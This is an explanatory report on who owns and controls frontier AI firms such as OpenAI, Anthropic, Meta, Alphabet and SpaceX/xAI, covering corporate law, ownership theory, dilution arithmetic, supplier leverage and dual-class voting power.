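# Who Owns and Who Controls the Frontier AI Firms

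## What does owning a company give its owner?

Frontier AI firms are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The most important American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and Alphabet, the parent of Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind. Each has shareholders, a board of directors and a chief executive, but the rules that connect them vary a good deal between firms. Those rules determine who collects the money if the business succeeds and who can dismiss the people in charge, and these may be different groups.

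Owning a company gives its owner two kinds of rights. *Cash-flow rights* are a claim on the firm's profits and on the value of its shares. The owner receives dividends when the directors declare them, the sale price when selling shares, and part of whatever remains if the company winds up. *Control rights* are the power to elect directors and to decide matters that contracts and law leave open. In the simplest company, every share carries one vote and an equal claim on profits, so a holder with 30% of the profits also has 30% of the votes. The law does not require this arrangement, and several of the frontier AI firms depart from it.

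### From the shareholders' vote to the chief executive

An American company can choose which state's law governs its internal affairs, and many large ones choose Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the company's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise. Owning shares therefore doesn't by itself give shareholders the right to run the company.

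Shareholders exercise power mainly by electing directors each year. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share has one vote unless the charter sets another number, and by default the candidates with the most votes win. Most seats have only one candidate, so a single vote can be enough to elect a director, according to Open Casebook, a free collection of law-school texts. Most large companies have adopted some kind of majority rule instead. Between elections, the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter waives that requirement. Directors cannot remove each other, a rule that the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, repeated in a 2010 case described in Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*.

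Shareholders normally cannot vote to dismiss a chief executive, because the board hires and dismisses officers. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a case in which shareholders tried to do so by written consent. The court held the dismissal ineffective because only the board had that power. In 2015 the same court had struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers. *Gorman v. Salamone*, by the law firm Hodgson Russ, explains that a charter can give shareholders this power but a bylaw cannot. Without such a charter clause, a majority owner must first replace enough directors, and the new directors must then agree to dismiss the chief executive.

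A company's charter can change most of this. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company issue shares with full, limited or no votes, and with different claims on dividends. A company may also give one group of shares the right to elect particular directors, and give some directors more votes than others.

Such charter terms are hard to undo later. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board must normally propose the change, a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it, and any class whose rights it would harm gets a separate vote. If the charter requires a larger majority for a decision, only that larger majority can remove the requirement. Whoever writes the charter while the company is small can therefore bind later shareholders, even much richer ones.

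The board also decides when to issue new shares and at what price, up to the number the charter authorises. Each issue to outsiders reduces the existing holders' percentage stake, which is called dilution.

### Why the gaps in contracts matter

A company's owner has the right to decide whatever its contracts leave open. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gave what is now the standard explanation. It splits rights over an asset into *specific rights*, which a contract lists, and *residual rights*, which cover everything else. Writing a contract for every contingency is impractical, so some decisions are always left to the owner. On this account, that is why the shareholders' vote carries so much weight, even though employees, lenders and customers have contracts with the company and regulators can forbid it from doing some things.

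They illustrate this with a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If the book sells better than expected and the publisher wants a second print run that the contract doesn't cover, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

The formal version has two firms and two dates. At the first date each manager *i* makes an investment, *a<sub>i</sub>*, in the relationship, perhaps money and perhaps only effort. At the second date somebody must decide how to use each firm's assets; call those decisions *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>. Manager *i* ends up with a benefit

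*B<sub>i</sub>*[*a<sub>i</sub>*, *φ<sub>i</sub>*(*q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub>)],

where *φ<sub>i</sub>* sums up how the two decisions affect him. No first-date contract can fix the *a*'s, the *q*'s or the *B*'s, because they are too complex to describe or impossible to prove in court. All it can do is name who will choose each *q*.

At the second date, both sides know the facts and can bargain freely, so they reach the efficient decision, here a second print run, whoever the owner is. But a printer who owns the press can threaten to refuse, so he takes more of the gain. The other side foresees this at the first date and invests less. Transferring ownership strengthens one manager's incentive to invest and weakens the other's, which is why Grossman and Hart treat every transfer of control as having a drawback. An owner also can't promise to interfere only when it helps, because residual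 rights are by definition the powers that nobody managed to specify in advance.

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduced ownership to a single power, the power to exclude other people from an asset, and showed how this gives the owner power over people. In their example, a tycoon would pay 240 for gourmet cruises on a yacht with a chef and a skipper. The chef must first spend 100 learning a cuisine that is useless anywhere else.

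- If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of 240, which is 80, and doesn't bother to learn.
- If the tycoon owns it, the skipper is replaceable. The chef bargains with one person, expects 120, and learns.

The chef, who has no other yacht to go to, works in the interest of whoever can shut him out of the galley. In an AI firm, the corresponding assets are presumably the computing clusters and the model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). A researcher whose work depends on them has reason to please whoever controls access, but less reason if a rival would readily provide another cluster.

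Hart and Moore also explain why rights to profits and rights to control are so easily separated. A firm can get a share of another firm's measurable profits by contract, so it needs ownership only if it wants control.

This theory has two weaknesses when applied to a large company. First, *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* objects that its proponents assume, without saying so, that residual rights are perfectly enforced, whereas real owners have to find out what is happening and then pay to stop it. Second, the models describe an owner dealing directly with a manager, while a listed company may have a million shareholders who barely look at the ballot. Those shareholders hold the formal right to decide, but management decides in practice. Still, the central claim seems right. It probably applies especially strongly to AI, because residual rights are worth more when contracts leave more out,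 and people write AI firms' charters and contracts years before anyone knows what the systems will be able to do.

### Who is the cheapest owner?

Grossman, Hart and Moore explain what an owner can do, while Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School examines who owners tend to be in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) and *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006). He defines owners as the people who hold both the right to control a firm and the right to its net earnings. They are nearly always also its *patrons*, people who deal with the firm as lenders, workers, suppliers or customers. On this view, an ordinary company is a cooperative whose members supply capital.

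Each group of patrons faces some cost in dealing with the firm by contract, and each would face some cost in owning it. The efficient owner is the group *j* that minimises

*C<sub>j</sub><sup>o</sup>* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *C<sub>ij</sub><sup>c</sup>*,

where the first term is the cost of ownership by group *j*, and the sum adds up the contracting costs of every group *i* while *j* is the owner.

Contracting works poorly when the firm can take advantage of the other side. Early in the twentieth century, American farmers could not tell what was in the fertiliser they bought, and sellers exploited this, so farmers set up supply cooperatives. Banks that issued Visa cards feared that Bank of America, which owned the brand, would exploit them once they had committed to it, and Bank of America eventually sold Visa to them. Investors face a similar risk. A firm that holds their money for decades can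 gamble with it or pay it out to others, and contracts do little to prevent this. Making investors the owners removes the firm's motive to exploit them.

Ownership also has drawbacks, because owners must bear risk, monitor managers and make decisions jointly. Hansmann concludes that the difficulty of joint decisions matters more than the difficulty of monitoring. Workers see management every day but rarely own large firms, while scattered shareholders, who monitor poorly, often do. When a firm has many owners, they nearly always want the same thing. Farm cooperatives stick to one crop, and some law firms once paid partners strictly by age to avoid quarrels over money. Investors all want returns, but an engineer near retirement and a new recruit may agree on very little.

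Worker ownership works best where the owners have similar jobs and need little outside capital, as in law partnerships. Hansmann suggests that rising capital needs are one reason investment banks moved from partnership to ownership by outside investors. By the same logic, a company that has to buy enormous amounts of computing power would be a poor candidate for worker ownership.

Some organizations work best without an owner. Donors to Oxfam, for example, cannot check whether the food arrived, and they are too scattered to run the charity. To protect donors, a nonprofit is barred from distributing its earnings to the people who control it, so they gain less by cheating, but they also gain less by running it well. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) suggests that such firms nonetheless survive in industries from AI to brewing because a shared purpose can motivate staff and restrain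 managers, and so substitute for shareholder control. Whether purpose can still do that with as much money at stake as there is in AI is an empirical question.

Hansmann's framework is useful here but has two limits. He infers that the forms of ownership that survive are efficient, which holds only if firms can change owners easily and if tax and regulation don't favor one form over another. More importantly, he counts only costs to a firm's patrons, the people who do business with it. He leaves out people who never dealt with an AI company but are harmed by what it builds, so the owner that minimizes costs for patrons could be a bad one for everyone else.

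### The legal forms

A *share class* is a group of shares that have the same votes, payouts and transfer rules under the company's charter. Founders commonly hold one class and public investors another.

A *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2021) requires its directors to balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs. Shareholders of a PBC still choose its directors and, for the most part, hold the power to sue them.

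In a *trust*, trustees hold property or powers and must use them for a stated purpose or for particular beneficiaries. Trustees who hold shares normally vote them. Delaware law also lets shareholders transfer stock to a voting trustee by written agreement, so that the trustee votes the stock while they keep the economic interest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board but has no financial stake in the company.

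A *foundation* is an organisation with assets and a purpose but no owners, and its board often chooses its own successors. A foundation that holds the controlling stake in a business is an *industrial foundation*.

A *non-tradable share* is one that its holder may not sell, or may sell only back to the issuer or to approved buyers. Milder limits, such as a right of first refusal, are common in private companies, according to Open Casebook. Under the Delaware Code's *Restrictions on transfer and ownership of securities* (2022), a permitted written restriction also binds later holders if the share certificate or the accompanying notice displays it conspicuously.

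### One company, four sets of controllers

Suppose a small AI company called Larch has 100 shares. Investors hold 55, the founder 20, the staff 20 and a trust 5. It makes $100 million this year and pays it all out as dividends, $1 million a share. Five directors run it. Larch could have any of the four charters below, and the dividends would be the same under each.

| Charter rule | Who can elect a majority of the board | That group's share of the profits |
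|---|---|---|
| Every share has one vote | Investors | 55% |
| The founder's shares have ten votes each, the rest one | Founder (200 of 280 votes) | 20% |
| The staff's shares, as a class, elect three directors | Staff | 20% |
| The trust's shares, as a class, elect three directors | Trust | 5% |

Now suppose Larch finishes a new model. The head of sales wants to release it immediately, the testers want four more months, and no law or contract settles the question. The board can decide, and it can replace a chief executive who refuses to carry out its decision. A list of who received which dividends would not show who chose those directors.

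Under the last charter, investors have most of the money at stake but cannot direct the decision. They can't easily vote the trust out either, because a board chosen by the trust would have to propose the amendment, and the trust's own class of shares would have to approve it separately. Investors who foresee this may pay less for their shares or ask for vetoes before they invest, so the trust's check on the company can make it harder to raise capital. It can also weaken accountability, because Larch's investors and staff may have no say in choosing the trustees.

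### Three levels of concentration

Larch's charter determines who holds power inside one firm. Power can also concentrate among firms, if a few companies, or one investor with control rights in several of them, make most of the decisions about frontier AI. It can also concentrate in the relationship between firms and the state or the public. Companies may become too important for a government to overrule, or a government may gain so much control over them that nobody else can check how it uses their systems.

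A change that distributes ownership more widely within each firm can concentrate control across the industry. When five rival companies are each controlled by their founder, power is heavily concentrated inside each firm, but each founder can still refuse to follow the others. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, could buy a majority of the votes in all five companies and pay every citizen a dividend. Cash-flow rights would then be spread about as widely as possible, but a single office would appoint all five boards.

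## Who owns the frontier AI firms, and how did the need for capital decide it?

Outside investors own most of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI developers that had no rich parent company to fund them. Training frontier models costs far more than their founders had, so both firms sold shares in repeated funding rounds to investment funds, cloud companies and the makers of their chips. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could draw on profits from their older businesses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek got its money from a hedge fund that its founder already ran.

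### Ownership in December 2026

OpenAI is still private, so its shareholder list is only partly known. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that after the company restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% and Microsoft held 27%, and that only the Foundation appoints the board. Both percentages are out of date. If neither holder bought more shares, OpenAI's two funding rounds of 2026 would have cut them to roughly 22% and 23%, before counting new shares for staff. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), gives the Foundation's wealth only in dollars. That sum is 20% of OpenAI at its March valuation and 13% at its November one, so it doesn't settle the Foundation's current percentage.

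SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, is the other very large holder. It has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and owns about 13%, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). SoftBank invested the last $30 billion in three equal payments in April, July and October 2026.

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its filings give more detail about its owners. Amazon holds about 14.7% and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Those figures date from before Anthropic enlarged the offering, so the actual stakes are probably a little lower. The seven co-founders' holdings at the end of September, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, or about 13% of the company. Anthropic doesn't name most holders below 5%, but Asianet Newsable's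 *Anthropic IPO* collects press reports that value the investment firm ICONIQ Capital's stake at about $17 billion and Menlo Ventures' at about $14 billion.

All these percentages depend on which shares are counted. The Tech Portal reports that at the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those for staff options. The founders' stake is about 9% on a fully diluted basis.

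SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI and gave Musk shares with extra votes before it listed in June 2026. The table's figures for Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek date from 2025, and later deals may have changed them.

| Firm | Largest economic owners | Holder of most votes | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (each perhaps a little over 20%), SoftBank (about 13%) | OpenAI Foundation, when it comes to directors | OpenAI Foundation |
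| Anthropic | Amazon (14.7%), Google (13.7%), seven co-founders (about 13%) | Co-founders' company (50.1% on general matters) | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the co-founders' votes decide the rest |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Elon Musk | Shareholders, with Musk's votes decisive |
| Alphabet | Index funds and other institutions; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a minority | Page and Brin (together just over half) | Shareholders, with Page and Brin's votes decisive |
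| Meta | Index funds and other institutions; Mark Zuckerberg (about 13%) | Zuckerberg (about 60%) | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg's votes decisive |
| Microsoft | Index-fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock | Nobody has a majority; one vote a share | Shareholders at large |
| Mistral (France) | ASML (about 11%), the founders, venture funds | Not public | Shareholders, on private terms |
| DeepSeek (China) | Liang Wenfeng, its founder (about 84%) | Liang | Liang |
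| MiniMax (China, listed in Hong Kong) | Founder Yan Junjie; investors including Alibaba | Yan, through shares with extra votes | Shareholders, with extra weight for Yan |

Microsoft is the only American company in the table where voting power is proportional to share ownership. Its dispersed shareholders could in principle replace the whole board, which nobody outside the founders' circle can do at Meta.

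### How selling shares shrinks a founder's stake

Dilution compounds when a firm repeatedly sells new shares. Suppose the founders own 60% of a firm, and new investors receive a fifth of it through new shares in each of five funding rounds. The founders keep four-fifths of their previous stake each time, so their ownership falls to 48%, 38%, 31%, 25% and finally about 20%. If every share carries one vote, they lose their majority in the first round.

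In general, a holder who starts with a fraction *s* and buys nothing more ends with

*s* × (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *d<sub>n</sub>*),

where *d* is the money raised in a round divided by the value of the firm just after it.

Dilution at a fair price doesn't make the founders poorer. If the firm in the example is worth $100 million before the first round, their 60% is worth $60 million. New investors pay $25 million for a fifth of a firm now worth $125 million, and the founders' 48% is still worth $60 million. This is why founders agree to it so readily. But their share of the votes falls with their stake, so founders who want to keep control have to write special voting rights into the charter.

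Under this formula, a high valuation also lets a firm with large costs raise the money it needs by selling a smaller share of itself. In the 2026 rounds, firms raised very large sums but often sold only a modest share of the company.

| Sale of new shares | Raised | Value of the firm | Approximate share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |
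| SpaceX listing, June 2026 | $75 billion | $1.77 trillion | 4% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion | 1% |
| Anthropic listing and private placement, November 2026 | $118 billion | $1.1 trillion | 11% |

OpenAI's figures come from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relies on CNBC's sources for the November round. SpaceX's figures come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. SpaceX raised about $11 billion more when its underwriters, the banks that sold the shares, used their option to buy additional shares. The percentages are simple divisions.

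Anthropic's listing was the largest on record. According to Anthropic (2026), the basic offering raised $81.3 billion, and the underwriters' option lifted the total to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion. The rest went to existing shareholders who sold. A private sale of shares to seven technology companies on the same terms added $26 billion.

Anthropic's founders were diluted more than the founders in the five-round example. If they began in 2021 with nearly the whole company, falling to 13% is equivalent to about nine rounds that each sold a fifth of it. Their stake shrank this much because the company had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026.

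OpenAI still needs outside money to operate. Interfax-Ukraine puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, excluding staff pay in shares. OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion in the November round at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu*. SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, joined the first part of the round at a lower valuation. OpenAI can't be very selective about its shareholders while it needs this much money, and if investors' enthusiasm falls further, its present owners will have to give up a larger share of the company for each dollar it raises.

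Anthropic's record sum is small compared with its spending commitments. The Tech Portal puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Adding the proceeds of the listing and the private sale brings the total to about $249 billion, a little over a quarter of the commitments.

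The bills fall due over years, and revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, so Anthropic isn't necessarily about to run out of money. But if growth slows, it will have to borrow, renegotiate with its suppliers or sell more shares, which would dilute its current owners' stakes.

### The suppliers who became shareholders

Much of the capital came from companies that sell the AI firms their computing power. Amazon and Google rent data centres to Anthropic, design chips for it, sell its models to their own customers and compete with it. Fortune (2026) reported before the listing that a contract capped Google's stake at 15%, and that in April Google had committed to invest up to $40 billion more. Google paid $10 billion immediately, and the other $30 billion depended on milestones.

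Amazon's position is harder to assess because it made much of its investment through *convertible notes*, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon would own about 23.8% of Anthropic if it had converted all of them. Amazon instead kept a cap on its ownership and remains a lender for the rest. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) gives the cap as 12%, presumably based on a broader count of shares than the one used for the 14.7%. Convertible notes postpone dilution, so the founders' percentage is higher today than it will be if the lenders convert.

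Nearly all the buyers in the $26 billion private sale were in the chip business. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion of shares each; AMD $2.5 billion; Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each; and TSMC, which manufactures chips for most of the others, $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* Together they bought a little over 2% of Anthropic. Google's $10 billion counts towards an investment it had already promised, according to Anthropic's filing, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*.

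All seven received Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights as the public's shares but no votes except where the law requires them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as mainly strategic business partners. If a holder sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to ordinary voting stock. The voting limit therefore applies to suppliers in particular, and Anthropic could take their money without giving them a vote in its elections.

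Some of that money comes back to the investors as sales. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, six times Microsoft's maximum investment, according to InfoCom's *Νέα συμμαχία στην AI* (2025). Critics worry that such deals make demand look stronger than it is. A more charitable reading is that the supplier takes part of its payment in shares because the customer is short of cash now and may be very valuable later. Both can be true of the same deal, and outsiders will be able to tell them apart only if the AI firm's own customers eventually pay enough to cover its bills.

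The same suppliers also back rival developers. Microsoft owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and TSMC's board has approved up to $500 million for each.

### Power without a vote

A supplier without votes may be able to decide how soon Anthropic gets its next hundred thousand chips, even though it can't dismiss the chief executive. Hart and Moore described this power to exclude somebody from an asset they need. Suppose Larch, the imaginary company from the previous section, rents all its computing from one cloud provider that owns none of its shares. The contract ends in June, and no other provider has spare capacity. The provider can ask for a higher price or the exclusive right to sell Larch's models. Larch's board would face the same choice whether it answered to the founder, the staff or a trust.

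Anthropic's dependence is milder than that but still substantial. It made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Reuters, in Business Standard, 2026). Reuters calculated that the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar they sold. At the end of 2025, the cloud platforms were responsible for collecting 60% of what customers owed Anthropic. The platforms can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warned investors that this could affect how much computing power they allocate to it and how hard they promote its products.

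Suppliers can also attach conditions to their money. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports, and Amazon's funding depends partly on computing capacity. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it, so $1 billion of rent becomes about $1.56 billion of debt after five years. Notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%, which would bring the debt to about $1.9 billion after five years. These terms give Anthropic a strong reason to maintain good relations with Broadcom, though Broadcom owns very little of its equity.

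OpenAI has had a similar relationship with Microsoft. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the commentator capefearadvisors writes that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of serving customers) and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft. OpenAI has since sought other suppliers, and InfoCom reports that it signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon in late 2025.

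Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it harder for any one supplier to exploit its dependence. Suppliers that own shares in Anthropic also have a reason not to harm it. Amazon's stake is worth more than $100 billion, so it would lose a good deal by withholding chips. But Amazon and Google sell competing models, and an owner of 14% bears only 14% of the loss when Anthropic's value falls, while keeping all of any business it wins from Anthropic as a result. Suppliers can probably influence prices, delivery dates and distribution, but it is much less likely that they could dictate a research programme or choose a chief executive.

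The commitments may matter more than any supplier's intentions. A company with $69.8 billion due in a year needs revenue soon, whoever elects its directors. If its testers ask for four more months before a release, the board has to weigh that request against payments it must make on fixed dates.

### Developers with smaller bills

DeepSeek avoided most of this. Liang Wenfeng made his money with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and used the fund's profits and computing clusters to start DeepSeek in 2023. According to Chinese company records that journalists examined in early 2025, he controlled about 84% of it, and people close to the fund held the rest. At that point it had no venture investors and no cloud company among its owners. Its ownership could have changed since without the public knowing, because DeepSeek is a private company and has no duty to disclose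 new investors.

Low costs made DeepSeek's independence from outside shareholders possible, though people often exaggerate how low they were. The well-known figure of under $6 million for its V3 model covered only the rental value of the chips during the final training run. It left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the clusters. A successful hedge fund could still pay the full bill, though none could pay Anthropic's. Power inside DeepSeek is about as concentrated as it can be, because Liang answers to no outside shareholder or trust.

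Mistral, the French developer, falls between the two models. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion and became Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11%. Like Nvidia's purchase of Anthropic stock, the investment made a company in the chip supply chain a part-owner of an AI developer, but ASML sells its machines to chip manufacturers and has no data centre it could shut Mistral out of.

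Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised less than $1 billion each, under a hundredth of what Anthropic raised ten months later. Although they needed less capital, both had already taken investment from Alibaba and Tencent, which run two of China's largest cloud businesses. DeepSeek had no cloud company as a shareholder, at least until early 2025, but it still relies on other companies for chips, and the American government decides whether Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's best ones.

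## What happens when founders sell the shares but keep the votes?

Founders who give their own shares extra votes can sell most of a company and still choose its board. Zuckerberg at Meta, Page and Brin at Alphabet, and Musk at SpaceX all have voting majorities with less than half the shares. Each company has a *dual-class structure*, with two or more classes of shares that carry unequal votes. The *wedge* is the gap between a holder's percentage of the votes and their percentage of the equity.

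The success of Google's 2004 listing showed other entrepreneurs that the market would accept founders selling shares but keeping the votes, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024).

### The arithmetic of ten votes a share

Suppose a founder holds all of a company's ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds shares with one vote. If the founder owns a fraction *e* of the equity, the founder's fraction of the votes is

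*v* = 10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*).

A founder with 10% of the equity holds 10 of every 100 shares. At ten votes each, those shares carry 100 votes, and the other 90 shares carry one vote each, so the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%. If *e* is the founder's fraction of the equity, the founder has a majority when 10*e* is greater than 1 − *e*, which requires a stake of more than one-eleventh of the company.

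| Founder's equity | Founder's votes | Wedge (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 |
| 25% | 76.9% | 51.9 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 |
| 9.1% (one-eleventh) | 50% | 40.9 |
| 5% | 34.5% | 29.5 |

Giving founders ten votes a share greatly slows their loss of control through dilution. The founders in the previous section's five-round example would keep their majority through eight such rounds and lose it in the ninth, when their stake falls to about 8%.

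Issuing shares with no votes further slows founders' loss of voting control. Alphabet has a class of these shares, called Class C, and pays its outside directors partly in it. Issuing Class C shares reduces the founders' percentage of the profits but not of the votes.

### Votes that cannot change a result

A shareholder with 39% of the votes may have no power. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, showed why in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). One of his cases was the county board of Nassau, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A proposal needed 58 votes to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it, and the member with 21 votes could never change the outcome.

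The *Banzhaf index* measures each voter's voting power. A voter is critical to a coalition if the coalition wins with that voter and loses without them. A voter's index is the number of possible coalitions to which they are critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all voters.

In a company whose three shareholders have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, any two of them make a majority, so each is critical twice and scores one-third. The holder of 2% has as much power as the others. If the first holder buys two points from the second, the split becomes 51%, 47% and 2%, and a coalition wins if and only if it includes the first holder. Nobody else's departure can change a result, so the first holder scores 1 and the others score zero. The same is true of any block above half, however many other shareholders there are.

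The index applies to decisions by simple majority. A charter or statute that requires a two-thirds majority, or a separate vote of one class, can give the other shareholders some power back. The index also leaves out their ability to sell their shares or embarrass the founder in public.

### Three companies with founder majorities

| Company | Founders' equity | Founders' votes | Wedge (percentage points) |
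|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | About 13% | About 61% | About 48 |
| Alphabet (Page and Brin together) | About 9–12% | 52.7% | About 40–44 |
| SpaceX (Musk) | About 46% | 82.3% | About 36 |

Meta is close to the textbook case. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the ten-vote Class B shares, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. By the formula, a 13% stake carries 60% of the votes, near the 61% that the proposal reports. His majority leaves every other Meta shareholder with a Banzhaf index of zero.

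At Alphabet, neither founder has a majority of the votes alone. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* reports that Page has 27.4% and Brin 25.3%. Its table omits Class C shares, so the founders' total equity has to be estimated. Their Class B shares, plus the Class C shares listed for Brin in Alphabet's *SEC Form 4* (2026), make up about 9% of the 12.1 billion shares in all classes. If Page also has about as many Class C shares as Class B, the total is about 12%.

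As long as Page and Brin agree, every other Alphabet shareholder scores zero on voting power. If they disagreed and all other shareholders voted together, any two of the three blocks could outvote the third, so each would score one-third. Each founder can therefore check the other by siding with the remaining shareholders, but no one can check Zuckerberg or Musk this way. Page and Brin would lose their joint majority if they sold about 71 million Class B shares, less than a tenth of what they hold.

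Musk's position is stronger than the formula suggests. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) projected that he would have 82.3% of the votes if the underwriters bought all their optional shares, and *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirms that they did. His shares include 1.3 billion that he has not yet earned but can already vote, and these carry about a fifth of the company's votes. He earns a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. The rest depend on market value and on data centres away from Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Without the unearned shares, he would own about 40% of the equity and still have about 78% of the votes.

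SpaceX's charter also lets Class B holders, voting alone, elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists. Musk therefore needs only a majority of Class B to choose most of the board. Other people hold fewer than 500 million of those shares, so he could cut his stake to roughly 4% of the company and still outvote them within the class. Only Class B holders can remove him as director, chairman or chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported that pension funds objected before the listing that he could be removed only if he voted for it himself.

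### What founders' votes have decided about AI

Zuckerberg's votes have protected his control of Meta more clearly than they have decided any AI question put to shareholders. At the annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal about oversight of the data Meta uses for AI and another about data protection and chatbots. *Meta AGM Results* gives the outcomes and attributes 3.42 billion votes to Zuckerberg. Based on the number of shares present, given in Meta (2026), all other shareholders at the meeting had at most 1.76 billion votes. If Zuckerberg opposed each proposal, as the board did, these figures give the minimum share of the other shareholders' votes that supported it.

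| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Support among all votes | Support among other holders' votes, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 26.5% | 78% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 59% |
| Oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 30% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 19% |

The AI proposals would probably have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. The proposals on equal votes and on publishing vote results by share class would have passed, although the equal-votes proposal was a request the board could have declined.

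Shareholders never vote on most large AI decisions. At the same meeting, Zuckerberg described his plans for AI in Meta's apps and advertising, personal agents, business agents and hardware, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026). Managers decide what to build and when to release it, under a board Zuckerberg can replace. Meta doesn't publish how its directors vote, so outsiders can't tell how often he has overruled them or whether he has needed to.

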